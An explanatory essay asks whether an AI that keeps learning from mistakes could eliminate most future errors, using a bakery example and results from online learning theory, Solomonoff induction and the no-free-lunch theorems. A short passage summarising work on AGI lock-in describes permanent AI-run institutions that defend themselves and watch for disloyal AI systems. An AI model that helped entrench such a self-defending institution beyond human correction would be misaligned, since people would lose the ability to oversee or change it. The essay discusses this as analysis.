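# Could an AI that keeps learning from its mistakes eliminate most future errors?

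## What is the argument that a learning AI could stop making mistakes?

A persistent learner is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that runs indefinitely, keeps its records and uses them to change its behaviour. People forget some of what they learn from experience, and much of the rest is lost when they retire or die. A persistent learner does not have to lose any of it. If it also corrected itself after every mistake, it should have fewer and fewer mistakes left to make, and after long enough it might make almost none. Whether this argument holds affects how far people could trust such a system with work that has to go right for decades. Some writers on the long-term future envisage AI-run institutions that last far longer.

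Set out in premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system persists: it does not wear out, and nobody switches it off or wipes its records.
2. When it makes a mistake, it notices.
3. It finds the cause.
4. It draws a lesson wide enough to cover similar cases.
5. It keeps the lesson and applies it whenever such a case comes up again.
6. The kinds of mistake open to it are finite in number, or the ones it has not yet made turn up more and more rarely.

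So the system's mistakes become rare and keep getting rarer. Most of these premises are about the system, but the claim that kinds of mistake run out is about the world the system works in, and better engineering of the learner cannot by itself make that claim true.

### The learning loop in a bakery

Suppose an AI runs a bakery. It orders the flour, sets the rising times and oven temperature, and decides how many loaves to bake. One morning in July, the loaves collapse.

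Flat loaves are easy to notice. A problem would be harder to notice if the bread were slightly too salty and a few customers went elsewhere. Finding the cause takes more work. That morning the bakery had a new sack of flour, a new delivery of yeast, and a kitchen at 31 degrees instead of the usual 22. The AI can look up earlier mornings with the same flour, and it can bake two small batches that differ only in temperature. Suppose it finds that the heat caused the problem. Warm dough rises faster, and dough that has risen for too long cannot hold its shape in the oven.

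The next step is to draw a lesson from the mistake, and its usefulness depends heavily on how broad it is. "Shorten the rise on 14 July" is almost useless. "Shorten the rise in July" is wrong on a cool July day and doesn't apply on a hot day in September. "Shorten the rise when the dough is warm" works in all of these cases, and also on a January morning when someone has left the oven door open. A lesson can also be too broad. A bakery that shortens every rise will sell dense bread on ordinary days.

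Storing the rule is easier for the AI than applying it. A January morning has very little in common with a July morning, so the AI must recognize that the dough is at the same temperature on both, even though the season is different.

Each time the AI learns from a mistake, it has one fewer kind of mistake left to make, where a "kind" is the set of cases that one lesson covers. If there are *K* kinds and the AI makes each one once, it makes *K* mistakes in total, however long it runs. If a bakery chain's AI made a million decisions a day and had 10,000 possible kinds of mistake, it would average at most one mistake in 36,500 decisions over its first year, and one in 365,000 over its first ten.

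The loop does not have to work perfectly for this. Suppose that noticing a mistake, finding its cause, drawing the lesson, keeping it and applying it each succeed nine times in ten, independently, and that after a failed round the AI gets another try the next time it makes the same kind of mistake. All five steps then succeed about 59 per cent of the time, so the AI makes each kind of mistake about 1.7 times on average, compared with once if the loop were perfect. Within the system, the more serious problem is a step that always fails for some kind of mistake. For instance, the AI can go on making a mistake for ever if it never notices it.

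### Mistakes, rates and totals

A mistake, or error, is a decision or prediction worse than one the system could have made with the information and computation it had, or could have obtained with reasonable effort. Bad luck does not count. Suppose the AI bakes 200 loaves based on a sound forecast, but a burst water main closes the street and leaves bread unsold. Baking that many loaves was not a mistake, but it would have been if the council had announced the closure a week earlier on a page the AI could have read in a second.

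This definition helps the argument because the learner isn't at fault for anything that nobody could have foreseen. But it also hurts the argument by tying the standard to the system's abilities, so each gain in computing power or access to information turns some decisions that used to be sound into poor ones. For example, a baker with only a notebook makes no mistake by ignoring satellite data, but a system that could analyze the data might.

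The error rate is the number of mistakes per decision (or per hour, mile or year) at a given time. Total errors are all the mistakes the system makes over the whole period. The rate can fall to zero while the total grows without limit. For example, suppose the chance of a mistake at the *n*-th decision is 1/√*n*. By the millionth decision, the chance is down to one in a thousand, but the expected total is about 2,000 and keeps growing without limit. If the chance is 1/*n*, the expected total grows far more slowly, to about 14 after a million decisions and 21 after a billion, but it still has no limit. The total levels off only if the chance falls appreciably faster than 1/*n*. With 1/*n*², the expected total stays below 1.65 however many decisions the system makes.

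### Four different claims

Someone who expects a learning AI to "stop making mistakes" may mean any of four things, listed here roughly in order of difficulty. A mistake is irrecoverable if the learner cannot act afterward or cannot restore what was lost.

| Claim | What it would still allow at the bakery |
|---|---|
| It never repeats a mistake | A new mistake every day |
| Its error rate tends to zero | Another ruined batch now and then, at longer and longer intervals, without end |
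| Its total errors are finite | Any amount of damage before the last mistake, whose date nobody can know in advance |
| It never makes an irrecoverable mistake | Flat loaves for ever, as long as the bakery does not burn down |

The ranking is by difficulty rather than strict logic, because a system could avoid every irrecoverable mistake and still make small ones, as with the flat loaves.

What it means to never repeat a mistake depends on what counts as the same mistake. If two mistakes are the same only when they match in every detail, almost any system will pass, because no two situations are identical, and the promise is worthless. If they are the same whenever one lesson would have covered both, and there are finitely many kinds of mistake, then a system that never repeats one will make only a finite number in total. This claim is stronger than it sounds, and it depends on how broadly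 each lesson applies and how many lessons the world requires.

An AI needs another way to avoid irrecoverable mistakes, because the learning loop begins with a mistake. If the bakery it runs burns down, the AI can no longer apply the lesson there. If a customer dies of an allergic reaction because a label left out the nuts, correcting the label is too late for that customer. In such cases the AI has to be right the first time, using what it has learned from other bakeries' fires, from near misses or from theory.

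### Who has argued this

The closest published source is Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long analysis of whether AI could make some features of civilisation permanent. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to store detailed values and goals without losing any information, and to build institutions that competently pursue those goals for at least millions of years, provided that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and gave it the means to defend itself. They focus on what is feasible and only briefly discuss how likely anyone is to do it.

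They discuss mistakes when they imagine such an institution watching for people or disloyal AI systems that might bring it down. The institution and its AI systems "would not be absolutely flawless", they write, but "every time a mistake was made and noticed, the system could adapt" to make such mistakes less probable. This learning loop depends on something noticing the mistake, and adapting lowers the probability of another one like it without bringing it to zero.

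Their case doesn't need more than this. Their institution survives its mistakes because any serious attempt to overthrow it would probably take many visibly dangerous steps, and because everything it depends on has copies in distant places. They describe an aligned AI system as one that pursues the goals set for it at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated human would. Such a system still occasionally acts badly by accident.

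They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could last that long without further technological progress. An institution that never wanted to face a dilemma it had not considered in advance could halt that progress altogether. New kinds of mistake would then stop appearing, but this is close to the opposite of a system that goes on learning. The philosopher William MacAskill also writes more about persistence than about freedom from error. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* (2025), he lists AGI-enforced institutions and "the first immortal beings" among developments with extremely lasting effects, but adds that he is not very confident they will occur.

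Brad Templeton, who follows the driverless car industry closely, makes a bolder statement in *The paradox on robocar accidents* (2018). He says that when developers find that their car has made a mistake, they fix the software, and that particular mistake "will generally never happen again". This is the claim about repeats, and he qualifies it. He expects it to hold best where the car perceived the road correctly but chose the wrong action. Where the car failed to see something, one failure usually teaches developers little about the next, and fog and snow stay hard whatever they learn. He also considers cars driven by a single neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following written rules. Developers would retrain the network after an accident, but the retraining might be very narrow, like the bakery's "14 July" rule.

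A commenter on the online essay *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* expects mistakes to "almost completely disappear above a certain level of extreme superintelligence". The commenter argues that a truly intelligent system would simulate the world from its smallest parts upwards, and that because those parts are identical and share the same few parameters, it would need far less data to get the simulation right. This argument has little to do with learning from failure. The essay's author, answering another reader, is more doubtful about how much can be worked out in advance. In the author's view, theory mostly comes from trying things and writing down what happened, so a system that attempts something radically new has no existing knowledge to help it. That reader suspects that existing data already hold a great deal of know-how that nobody has extracted. None of them has a way to settle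 the question, but a system that must avoid irrecoverable mistakes depends on how much it can work out before it acts.

Sebastian Thrun, who founded the Google laboratory where the company's self-driving car began, makes an even broader claim. In the short PBS television talk *Sebastian Thrun*, he predicts that with AI people will "solve every problem and know everything there is to know", but he gives no argument for it.

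The near-zero version of the claim therefore extends what Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman wrote by adding the premise that kinds of mistake run out. The persistence and a sketch of the loop come from their work, but they do not assert this premise.

### What an AI would have that people lack

Digital records need not decay. If a computer keeps several copies of each piece of data and uses the majority value, the chance that random damage changes the result falls exponentially with the number of copies. With a one per cent chance of damage to each copy, three copies give a wrong majority about 3 times in 10,000, and five copies about once in 100,000. *AGI and Lock-in* covers computation as well as storage, and says that a calculation of *w* steps needs roughly *w* log *w* steps to keep errors from piling up, which is practical even for enormous calculations. This assumes that the copies fail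 independently, so they have to be far apart, because an earthquake can destroy every copy in a building. *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay on AI risk, counts perfect memory of everything a system has taken in among the advantages that would make it formidable.

Perfect storage protects only the data. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that error correction does not prevent unwelcome changes that arise when a program processes its data correctly. If the bakery's AI wrongly blames the yeast, perfect storage will preserve that lesson for a million years, just as it would have preserved the correct lesson about heat.

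Geoffrey Hinton (2023) argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that a digital AI can also keep its knowledge when its hardware dies, because the same model can run on different machines. In remarks that MIT Sloan reported, he called this "immortality" but added that "it's not for us." A brain, or an analog computer that exploits the quirks of its own circuits, loses its knowledge when the hardware dies. A successor can learn only by imitating the old machine's outputs, and Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

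It is unclear how much institutions lose through death. Finnveden and his co-authors cite Bryan Caplan, who regards succession as by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but they also cite an unpublished analysis by Anders Sandberg, which indicates that the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both sources concern rulers, but institutions can also lose knowledge when ordinary staff leave, as when a bakery loses its best recipe because an assistant retires.

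The larger advantage may be copying. Thousands of identical digital agents can study different data, then pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves. Hinton says this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person. In a chain of 10,000 bakeries, a mishap that a single shop has once in 27 years happens somewhere about once a day, and every shop can learn from it by the next morning. But identical copies also have identical faults, so if the first heatwave covers the whole country, the loaves collapse in all 10,000 shops at once.

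An AI could also rehearse. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe AI systems that test copies of themselves in simulated situations, especially high-stakes ones, to find out where they fail. The bakery's AI could go through a thousand simulated hot mornings before the first real one. No person can do anything comparable, and it is the best answer available to irrecoverable mistakes, because a failure in simulation does no damage to the real bakery. Rehearsal works to the extent that the simulation resembles the bakery. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also concede that testers cannot feasibly generate some inputs, such as very large ones that build up over long periods.

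### Sandberg's doubts

Anders Sandberg (2023), in an essay for The Conversation, concludes that technology will not put an end to repeated mistakes. He first gives two reasons why people repeat them. Often they never learn the lesson, because they would rather ignore an embarrassing failure than work out why it happened. Other times they have learned the lesson but do not see that it applies. Sandberg thinks Napoleon, for example, should have recognised that his march on Moscow resembled the Swedish king Charles XII's failed attempt about a century earlier.

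The objection that lessons go unstored is weaker when applied to machines. Embarrassment doesn't stop computers from recording mistakes, and nothing in Sandberg's essay suggests otherwise. His doubt is about whether they can recognize when a lesson applies. He argues that remembering differs from fetching a file from a known place because it requires spotting a similarity that nobody has pointed out. A machine that can search all its records for similarities will find plenty, and many will be false. For example, it may notice that a series of failed dates all involved dinner, when dinner was never the problem. If its owner lowers the sensitivity, it will fail to give some warnings that are needed. Sandberg regards this as a fundamental problem for any advisor, human or artificial.

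Suppose 10 out of 10,000 batches of dough are going to collapse. On a strict setting, the AI catches seven of them and raises false alarms on 1% of the sound batches, or about 100. On a looser setting, it catches nine but raises false alarms on 5%, or about 500. The looser setting saves two more batches but adds about 400 false alarms. Because failures are rare, even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than there are failures, and this imbalance grows as failures become rarer.

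Perfect records help less here than one would expect. Suppose the AI records 1,000 facts about each morning, all irrelevant to bread and each true on half of all mornings. After three collapsed loaves, about 125 of them will have been true every time. After ten, about one will. More failures rule out the coincidences, but repeated failures are much less acceptable when they are fires than when they are collapsed loaves.

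Optimists have a good reply. The trade-off between missed warnings and false alarms is fixed only for a given level of skill at telling cases apart, so a more skilled system can have fewer of both. Templeton makes a version of this point to a reader who objects that nobody can prove that a retrained network is free of new faults. He answers that such classifiers have precision (the share of their alarms that are right) and recall (the share of real cases that they catch), and that developers can keep raising both with work. A machine can also work through false alarms that would exhaust a person. It can check 500 suspect batches, or bake a test loaf with the radio on to find out whether the radio matters. But at any level of skill short of perfection, somebody must still choose how to balance missed warnings against false alarms. Extreme caution can also make a system slow to respond. *Increasingly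 bizarre typos?*, a blog essay, compares this to a heater controller with very heavy damping, which lets in hardly any errors but has a "molasses-like" response.

Sandberg also worries that AI systems make new kinds of mistake. People know human mistakes and can watch for them, but a machine may go wrong in ways nobody imagined. Someone who expects learning to eliminate most errors could reply that if the AI or its owners trace the cause of a new mistake, it becomes a known mistake like any other. That reply is reasonable, but it assumes that someone notices the mistake and that the business using the AI survives it.

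Sandberg's remaining objection is that as parts improve, designers add features instead of sticking with what works, which makes the result less reliable than it could be. The optimist may answer that this is a choice, not a limit on learning. Sandberg himself grants that the cars and computers of fifty years ago were both less capable and less reliable than today's, so the added complexity has not cancelled the whole gain. He also allows that careful design can make some mistakes very hard to commit, as when a microwave oven cuts its radiation as soon as someone opens the door. Designers take this trouble where the stakes are high, and they could do so more often.

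The whole argument assumes that *K*, the number of kinds of mistake, eventually stops growing, but the habit of adding features could keep increasing it. A forecast in Mind Matters (2020) is that AI failures will become steadily more frequent and more serious as systems become more capable. That could happen even while the error rate falls, simply because more systems would be making more decisions about more important things. *AGI isn't close*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that problems never run out, since every solved problem brings new ones. On that view, *K* has no final value. Suppose the bakery chain keeps adding products, and each year's new products bring 20 new kinds of mistake that the AI makes once each. At a million decisions a day, its error rate never drops below about one in 18 million. That rate is excellent by human standards, but it stops falling, and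 the total number of mistakes grows by 20 a year for as long as the chain stays open.

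## Under what conditions can a learner be proved to stop making mistakes?

To prove that a learner will eventually stop making mistakes, mathematicians have to specify exactly what it has left to learn, usually by listing the rules that the world might follow. If the right rule is on the list and the list is not too rich, the learner makes a finite and often small number of mistakes. The theorems differ mainly in which lists they allow and in how well a learner can still do when the right rule is missing.

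### Halving the list

Suppose the bakery's AI has to predict whether each batch of dough will collapse. It looks at the facts about the batch, makes its prediction, and then sees whether the batch collapses. It starts with *N* candidate rules, each of which gives a yes or no prediction for every possible batch. One rule is always right, but the AI does not know which.

*Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) analyses a simple method for this setting, the halving algorithm. The AI keeps a list of the rules that have been right about every batch so far and predicts whatever most of them predict. When it sees the outcome, it crosses off every rule that was wrong.

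Whenever the AI is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are wrong too, so it crosses off at least half the list. The right rule always stays. A list of *N* rules can halve at most log₂ *N* times before only one rule is left, so the AI makes at most log₂ *N* mistakes, however long the bakery runs. That is at most 9 mistakes for a list of 1,000 rules and at most 99 for a list of 10³⁰.

The bound is so low because what the AI learns from one failure applies to many other batches. If a batch collapses on a hot July morning, the AI eliminates every rule that predicted good bread that day, including rules that would have made wrong predictions in September. Squaring the number of rules only doubles the maximum number of mistakes.

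The proof makes no assumption about the batches, so the bound holds even if an opponent chooses them and puts them in the worst order. For the same reason, nobody can say when the mistakes will come. Littlestone describes a learner that sees one example repeatedly and only later sees others that it cannot yet answer. The bakery might run at 22 degrees for ten years without a wrong prediction and still have nearly all its mistakes ahead when the first heatwave comes. A long record without mistakes is therefore weak evidence that the learner has finished learning.

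The proof holds only if the right rule is on the list and stays the same. The AI must also see the true outcome every time and survive each mistake.

Checking every possible rule is also impractical, because an AI that checked a billion rules a second would need about 30 trillion years to go through 10³⁰ of them once. Littlestone's main result is a faster algorithm for certain simple kinds of rule, such as "the dough collapses if it is warm or the yeast is old". The algorithm keeps one weight for each recorded fact instead of one entry for each possible rule, and the bound on its mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant facts. Going from a thousand irrelevant facts to a million roughly doubles that part of the bound. This somewhat eases Sandberg's worry about coincidences, as long as the true rule is one of these simple kinds.

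### When there are infinitely many rules

If the list is infinite, the logarithm of its size gives no useful bound on mistakes. Some infinite lists are still easy to learn, but others are impossible to learn even though they look very simple.

Suppose an AI has to learn the temperature *t* at or above which dough collapses. If the thermometer reads in tenths of a degree between 15 and 40, there are about 250 possible rules, and halving allows at most 7 mistakes. If *t* can instead be any real number and the thermometer is perfectly precise, an opponent can always pick a temperature between the hottest dough known to be safe and the coolest known to collapse. Both outcomes are still possible there, so the opponent can announce whichever one the AI did not predict, and can keep doing this forever.

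The Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force. It is the largest number *d* for which the opponent can ask *d* yes-or-no questions in a row, choosing each one based on the answers so far, such that every possible pattern of answers fits some rule on the list. A learner can always keep its mistakes down to *d*. For each new case, it splits the remaining rules by whether they give the answer yes or no, and predicts the answer of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension *d*, because then the opponent could have asked this question first and *d* more afterwards, making *d* + 1 in all. So whenever the learner is wrong, the remaining rules have a smaller dimension than before, which limits the total number of mistakes, as *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) explains.

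No deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than *d* mistakes. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) proves that, for learners that choose some of their predictions at random, a modified dimension gives the best possible expected number of mistakes.

The dimension can be far below log₂ *N*. Suppose each rule says that one particular batch will collapse and every other batch will be fine. The AI can predict "fine" every time and be wrong once, even if the list of rules is infinite. The dimension can also be infinite, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) gives an example on the interval from 0 to 1.

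A learner can sometimes be guaranteed to make only finitely many errors even when the Littlestone dimension is infinite. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) considers a physicist looking for a law of nature through an endless series of observations. Lu assumes that the law is fixed from the start, so no opponent can change it along the way. Under this assumption, the physicist can be guaranteed to make only finitely many errors exactly when the candidate laws can be divided into classes numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with a finite Littlestone dimension.

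His method scores each class by adding its number to the mistakes the best learner for that class would have made so far. The physicist follows the class with the lowest score. If the true law is in class *k*, which has dimension *d*, the score of that class never rises above *k* + *d*, so the physicist never follows a class with a higher score. Lu shows that the total number of mistakes stays below (*k* + *d*)². With *k* = 20 and *d* = 5, for example, the limit is 625 mistakes.

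This covers any threshold that is a fraction, such as 27.4 degrees, because fractions can be put in a numbered list, but it does not cover all real numbers. The guarantee is also weak in practice. There will be a last mistake, but because the physicist does not know *k*, nobody can say in advance how many mistakes will come before it.

### Every program at once

The broadest list of this sort contains every computer program. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using it to predict a sequence of zeros and ones. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, gives each program a weight that halves with each extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. It considers only the programs whose output agrees with the data so far, and compares the total weight of those that continue with a 0 to the total weight of those that continue with a 1.

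Suppose the data come from some environment, which may be random, as long as a program can compute its probabilities. Let *K* now stand for the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the probability that Solomonoff's method gives and the true probability, and square it. Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, shows that the expected total of these squares, over an endless sequence, is at most

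(ln 2)/2 × *K*, or about 0.35 *K*,

plus a constant that depends on the programming language. The derivation is short.

1. The vote includes the true environment, with a weight of roughly 1 in 2ᴷ. So the probability that the method gives to any stretch of data is at least about 1/2ᴷ of the true probability.
2. In logarithms, the method falls short of the truth by at most *K* ln 2, however long the data run on.
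3. This shortfall is the sum of the shortfalls at each step, and on average each of those is at least twice the squared difference in probability. Half of *K* ln 2 is therefore enough to cover all the squared differences.

If the program is 1,000 bits long, the total is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. The expected number of predictions that are off by more than ten percentage points is then at most 34,700, however long the method runs. If the environment has no randomness, the expected number of wrong predictions is at most *K* ln 2, or about 693.

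If the chance of a mistake on the *n*th prediction is 1/*n*, the squares of those chances add up to a finite total, but the expected number of mistakes is infinite. Hutter notes this gap and proves that if a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make only finitely many errors, Solomonoff's method also makes only finitely many. In noisier environments, the extra errors grow with the square root of the unavoidable ones. For example, if the fully informed predictor would get 10 million out of a billion predictions wrong in an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, Solomonoff's method would add at most about 118,000 errors.

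This is the strongest formal support the optimist has. It doesn't require a supplied shortlist of rules or cases that resemble one another. It also gives a reason for the argument's most doubtful premise, that kinds of mistake eventually run out. They run out because the world has a finite description and each serious error counts against a fixed limit.

However, the number of mistakes allowed may be enormous, because *K* measures the complexity of the whole environment, including parts irrelevant to the learner's task. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, give the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. The rule is simple, but any realistic description of which films exist is very complex, and the bound depends on both. Similarly, the rule for collapsing dough might take a few hundred bits, but a program that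 also produced the weather, the harvests and the customers might take a billion. The bound would then allow almost 700 million wrong predictions, so an AI making a million predictions a day could be wrong every time for nearly two years.

Bauwens and Kuznetsov therefore count only the errors in predicting the answers, not the films. If the rule runs within a set time, the squared errors still have a finite total, which depends on the length of the rule. But the total of the unsquared errors can grow without limit, though very slowly, even when the right answer is always "no". They note that this total stays finite under a variant of Solomonoff's method that treats the films as given instead of predicting them.

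Another weakness is that the guarantee holds only on average. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* explains that a finite total error means errors far enough in the future must be small for most histories, but not for all.

The larger problem is that no computer can carry out the method. It requires knowing what every program eventually prints, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of these. A computer can run more and more programs for longer, and its estimates will converge on the right values, but there is no way to tell when they are close. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) likewise describes the length of the shortest program as incomputable but "limit computable".

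A cleverer design can't get round this limit either. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that for every predictor a computer can run, there is a sequence that it cannot predict at all. To build the sequence, we run the predictor on the bits so far and add the opposite of the bit it expects next. The predictor is wrong every time, even though a program produced the sequence and a different predictor could get every bit right. Any AI we can build can therefore learn to predict the output of only some of the programs on Solomonoff's list, and limited computing power narrows the range further.

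### When no rule on the list is right

The halving algorithm also fails if the best rule on the list is only nearly perfect. If that rule is wrong about one batch in a million, the AI permanently crosses it off when that batch arrives. Once every rule has made a mistake, the list is empty.

A less strict method gives every rule a starting weight of 1 and cuts that weight by a small fraction each time the rule is wrong, instead of discarding the rule. For each batch, the AI picks a rule at random, favouring those with more weight, and follows it. The AI may never stop making mistakes, because every rule on its list may keep making them. Mathematicians can prove a limit only on its regret, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best single rule on the list. Over *T* batches with *N* rules, the expected regret is at most √(*T* ln *N* / 2), whatever the outcomes are.

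To see why, suppose each error multiplies a rule's weight by *e*^(−η), where η is a small number. When the AI is likely to be wrong, most of the weight is on rules that are wrong, so the total weight shrinks quickly. But the total can never be less than the weight of the best rule, which shrinks only when that rule is wrong. Comparing the two gives a regret of at most (ln *N*)/η + η*T*/8. The first term comes from not knowing at the start which rule is best, and the second comes from overreacting to single outcomes. Choosing η to make the two terms equal gives the square root.

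For a million rounds and 1,000 rules, each error should reduce a rule's weight by about 0.7 per cent. The regret is then at most about 1,860 mistakes, or 0.19 per cent of rounds. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) combines this method with halving. The combined algorithm has a slightly higher regret bound in the same case, about 1,870, but makes fewer than log₂ *N* mistakes if one of the rules is always right.

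The limit on regret rises slowly as the list of rules gets longer. With 10³⁰ rules, the regret over a million rounds is at most about 5,900, roughly three times the limit with 1,000 rules. Over 100 million rounds with 1,000 rules, the limit rises to about 18,600, but that is only 0.019 per cent of rounds. The rate tends to zero while the total grows without end, and no algorithm can avoid this in the worst case. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* reports a proof that the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least √(*dT*/8), where *d* is the Littlestone dimension. With 1,000 rules the dimension is at most 9, which gives a minimum of about 1,060 over a million rounds.

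Low regret can still mean poor predictions. If all 1,000 rules are about the phases of the moon, and the best of them is wrong a fifth of the time, the AI will still be wrong about a fifth of the time, with almost no regret. Some of those errors may be due to chance, and no rule could have avoided them. But any errors caused by warm dough are mistakes, and reweighting the rules can't correct them.

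### How fast the errors fall

These bounds hold even if an opponent picks the worst possible cases. A real bakery's task is usually easier, because tomorrow's batches are much like today's. In *A Theory of Universal Learning*, Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020) assume that the examples come independently from one fixed source, and that the list contains rules with error rates arbitrarily close to zero. They ask how quickly the chance of an error on the next example can fall as the learner sees more examples.

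Apart from a few trivial lists, the error can fall in only three ways: exponentially, in proportion to 1/*n*, or arbitrarily slowly. The examples in the table come from Bousquet and colleagues, restated in terms of a bakery. The numbers are calculated from the simplest curve of each type, and a real learner's curve would be stretched or squeezed depending on the source of its examples.

| How the error falls | A list of rules with this rate | Examples needed to reach 1 in 100 | Examples needed to reach 1 in a million |
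|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentially | Any finite list of three or more rules; "yeast fails after *t* days", for any whole number *t* | 5 | 14 |
| As 1/*n* | "Dough collapses at *t* degrees or above", for any real number *t* | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Arbitrarily slowly (here as 1/ln *n*) | Practically every conceivable rule | About 3 × 10⁴³ | A number with more than 434,000 digits |

In the finite case, a rule that is wrong one per cent of the time has a 99 per cent chance of fitting each example. After 2,000 examples, the chance that any such rule on a list of 1,000 still fits all the data is about two in a million.

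The rate depends on how long an opponent's questions could go on. With the yeast rule, the number of mistakes can't be bounded in advance, because *t* might be huge. But once one sample fails at 500 days, only 500 possible values of *t* are left, and the learner can repeatedly halve that range. So the questions always end, and the error falls exponentially. With real-valued temperatures, the questions can go on for ever, and the best possible rate is 1/*n*. In the slow case, the opponent can ask one question, then two at once, then three, and so on for ever, with every combination of answers still possible.

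"Arbitrarily slowly" means that for any learner and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a source of examples on which the learner repeatedly does no better than that rate, even though its error tends to zero. Proving that an AI's error rate tends to zero therefore doesn't show that the AI would become accurate within any practical length of time.

*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends this result to noisy cases, where no rule on the list is right and error is measured as the excess over the best rule's error. A finite list still gives an exponential rate, and a list on which the questions always end gives a nearly exponential one. Where the rate was 1/*n*, it becomes slightly better than 1/√*n*, so getting within one percentage point of the best rule takes on the order of 10,000 examples instead of 100. The slow lists are as slow as before.

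The designer of a persistent learner therefore has to choose how many rules it will consider. An AI with a short list learns fast, but the right rule may not be on it, while an AI that considers every rule may learn with no limit on how long it takes. Lu's numbered classes are a sensible compromise, since the learner starts near the top of the list and moves down only when the rules there fail. The number of mistakes then depends on how far down the right rule is, which the designer can only guess.

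### No free lunch

All these guarantees assume something about the world, even if only that a program could produce it. The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, show what happens without such an assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the previous days. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible ways of predicting. Each way of predicting makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the eight histories, they all do exactly as well as guessing.

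Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, a baker is as justified in picking the forecasting method that did worst in tests as the one that did best.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion. Counting all histories equally amounts to assuming that each day's oatmeal is an independent coin toss, which leaves nothing to learn. Wolpert defended this weighting by arguing that any other also needs a justification, but they reply that he is the one making the claim and has not justified his own weighting. The coin-toss world is also less of a problem for the optimist than it seems. A very short program describes a fair coin, so Solomonoff's method would soon give each outcome a probability close to a half. Half of its guesses would be wrong, but only through bad luck, so these would not count as mistakes.

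A weaker version of the theorem still holds and is harder to dismiss. For any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another learner does well. One example is a sequence in which each item is the opposite of what the first learner predicts. So every learner has a bias, in the sense that doing well in some worlds means doing badly in others.

David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century, now known as the problem of induction. Logic alone cannot show that the future will resemble the past, because we can suppose without contradiction that bread will poison people tomorrow. Experience cannot show it either, because using past experience as evidence about the future already assumes that the future will resemble the past. A record of correct predictions, however long, therefore does not by itself guarantee that the next one will be correct.

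The usual reply is that the world has structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls it absurd to suppose that all observations are equally likely in real life. It adds that Solomonoff induction requires only that some structure exists, and nobody has to specify what kind.

This reply helps the optimist considerably, because it removes the reason for treating all learners as equals and makes it sensible to favor one that prefers simple rules and drops those that fail. But it does not solve Hume's problem of induction, since all the evidence that the world is structured comes from the past. It also does not show that a particular AI can find this structure. The sequence that defeats a given predictor is perfectly structured, and the program that generates it need not be much longer than the predictor. Nor can the reply be used to calculate how many mistakes are still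 to come, because a world that takes a billion bits to describe is structured too.

Some philosophers, among them Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha, think Hume was wrong to look for one principle behind all learning. In their view, each inference rests on its own local assumption, such as that this month's yeast behaves like last month's. Sterkenburg and Grünwald find this closer to how people investigate things, but they doubt that it settles the matter, because each local assumption needs support from another inference with assumptions of its own. They conclude only that most standard learning algorithms take a set of candidate rules as an input, alongside the data, and that theory can show an algorithm does as well as possible given that set. Such a proof doesn't establish whether the set suits the bakery.

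If the yeast starts behaving differently, an AI that keeps learning can notice that its predictions are getting worse, test a sample and add new rules to its list. But halving limits the mistakes only while the true rule stays the same and is on the list, so after each such change the AI may make more mistakes, up to a new limit.

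## How often will it meet situations it has never seen?

The bakery's AI may face a situation its experience doesn't cover because the yeast has changed, or because that kind of situation is so rare that it hasn't come up before. Rare situations are easier to analyse than changing ones, and a simple model shows how quickly a learner encounters them.

### One mistake for each kind

Suppose an AI errs the first time it meets each kind of situation, but never again on that kind. Hutter (2021) analyses such a learner in *Learning Curve Theory*. The learner stores past cases in a table and has no answer for any case that isn't there.

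Let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the next decision is of kind *i*, whatever came before. After *T* decisions, the chance that kind *i* has never come up is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵀ. The AI errs on its next decision only if an unmet kind comes up, so its expected error rate is the sum, over all kinds, of

*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵀ.

This sum is the expected value of what statisticians call the missing mass, the probability that the next case is of a kind not seen before.

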